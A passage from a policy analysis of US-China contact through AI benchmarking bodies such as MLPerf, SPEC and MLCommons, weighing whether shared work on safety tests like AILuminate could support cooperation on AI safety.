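There is little direct evidence of the companies' own views. Tencent's opt-out from AILuminate's Chinese trial could reflect a general ban on benchmarking, so it is weak evidence about the company's interest in safety. A record of MLCommons' invitations would be more useful. Lack of interest would be a convincing explanation if Alibaba had left an invitation unanswered, but the small circle from which MLCommons recruited would matter more if it never invited Alibaba.

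### Benchmarking as a channel for safety contact

Engineers from American and Chinese companies still work together on benchmarking committees. SPEC lists IEIT as a member of its server efficiency committee, alongside AMD, Dell, HPE, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. If such committees can continue in the current political climate, they might also be useful for contact on AI safety.

Any agreement to limit dangerous AI capabilities would need tests that both sides accept. Engineers would have to settle which answers count as dangerous, how many prompts to use and how to stop developers from training models to pass the tests. Benchmark committees already deal with much the same problems, and members who have spent years arguing over the rules of speed tests would at least know how to reach a compromise with a competitor.

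David Reiner, SPEC's president, warned that excluding listed companies from work on energy efficiency benchmarks risked dividing the global standards process. Another participant in technical bodies, in a comment quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security, went further and argued that large listed companies might withhold the security vulnerabilities they discover if other countries shut them out. Both had an interest in looser rules, and neither was talking about catastrophic risks from AI. The point about vulnerabilities still applies to AI, because a flaw that a Chinese laboratory finds in a widely used open model could affect American users too.

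However, speed benchmarks are a poor channel for exchange on safety. A score in tokens per second does not show whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Results for large clusters give at most a rough idea of how much computing power a company can use, and Chinese companies have stopped providing such results. The engineers who tune servers also rarely study dangerous capabilities or decide whether to release a model.

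Benchmarks can also help rivals, because MLPerf's submitters learn from one another's code. That is good for the industry but less welcome to an American official who wants to slow down Chinese AI. Safety tests carry a different risk. A detailed set of questions about biological weapons could show a developer where its model is weak, but it could also guide someone who wanted a more dangerous model. The owners of a safety test therefore have to be more careful about sharing it if it is good at finding harmful knowledge.

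Past contact has also been fragile. Chinese companies dropped out of MLPerf's main speed rounds once the chip controls tightened, despite six years of working together. Singer and colleagues expected contact between CnAISDA and the United States to be difficult because the American safety institute's future was uncertain, the US government was more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks, and attitudes in both countries were hawkish. These problems could also affect a benchmark committee.

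On balance, shared work on safety tests looks more promising than using MLPerf as a meeting place. MLCommons' trial in Chinese produced suspiciously high rates of violating answers, and it is unclear whether the models gave bad answers or the automatic evaluators misgraded them. As a modest start, CAICT and MLCommons could each have native Chinese speakers grade the same few hundred answers to published practice prompts, then compare the results. They would learn where the evaluators go wrong and where Chinese and American ideas of a harmful answer differ, without exchanging secret prompts or chip technology.

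CAICT would be a natural partner because it already has ties to SPEC, and it may be easier to recruit than a developer with a commercial reputation to protect. MLCommons released the French version of AILuminate at the February 2025 Paris summit, where CnAISDA also held its launch event, but it is unclear whether the two have discussed working together.
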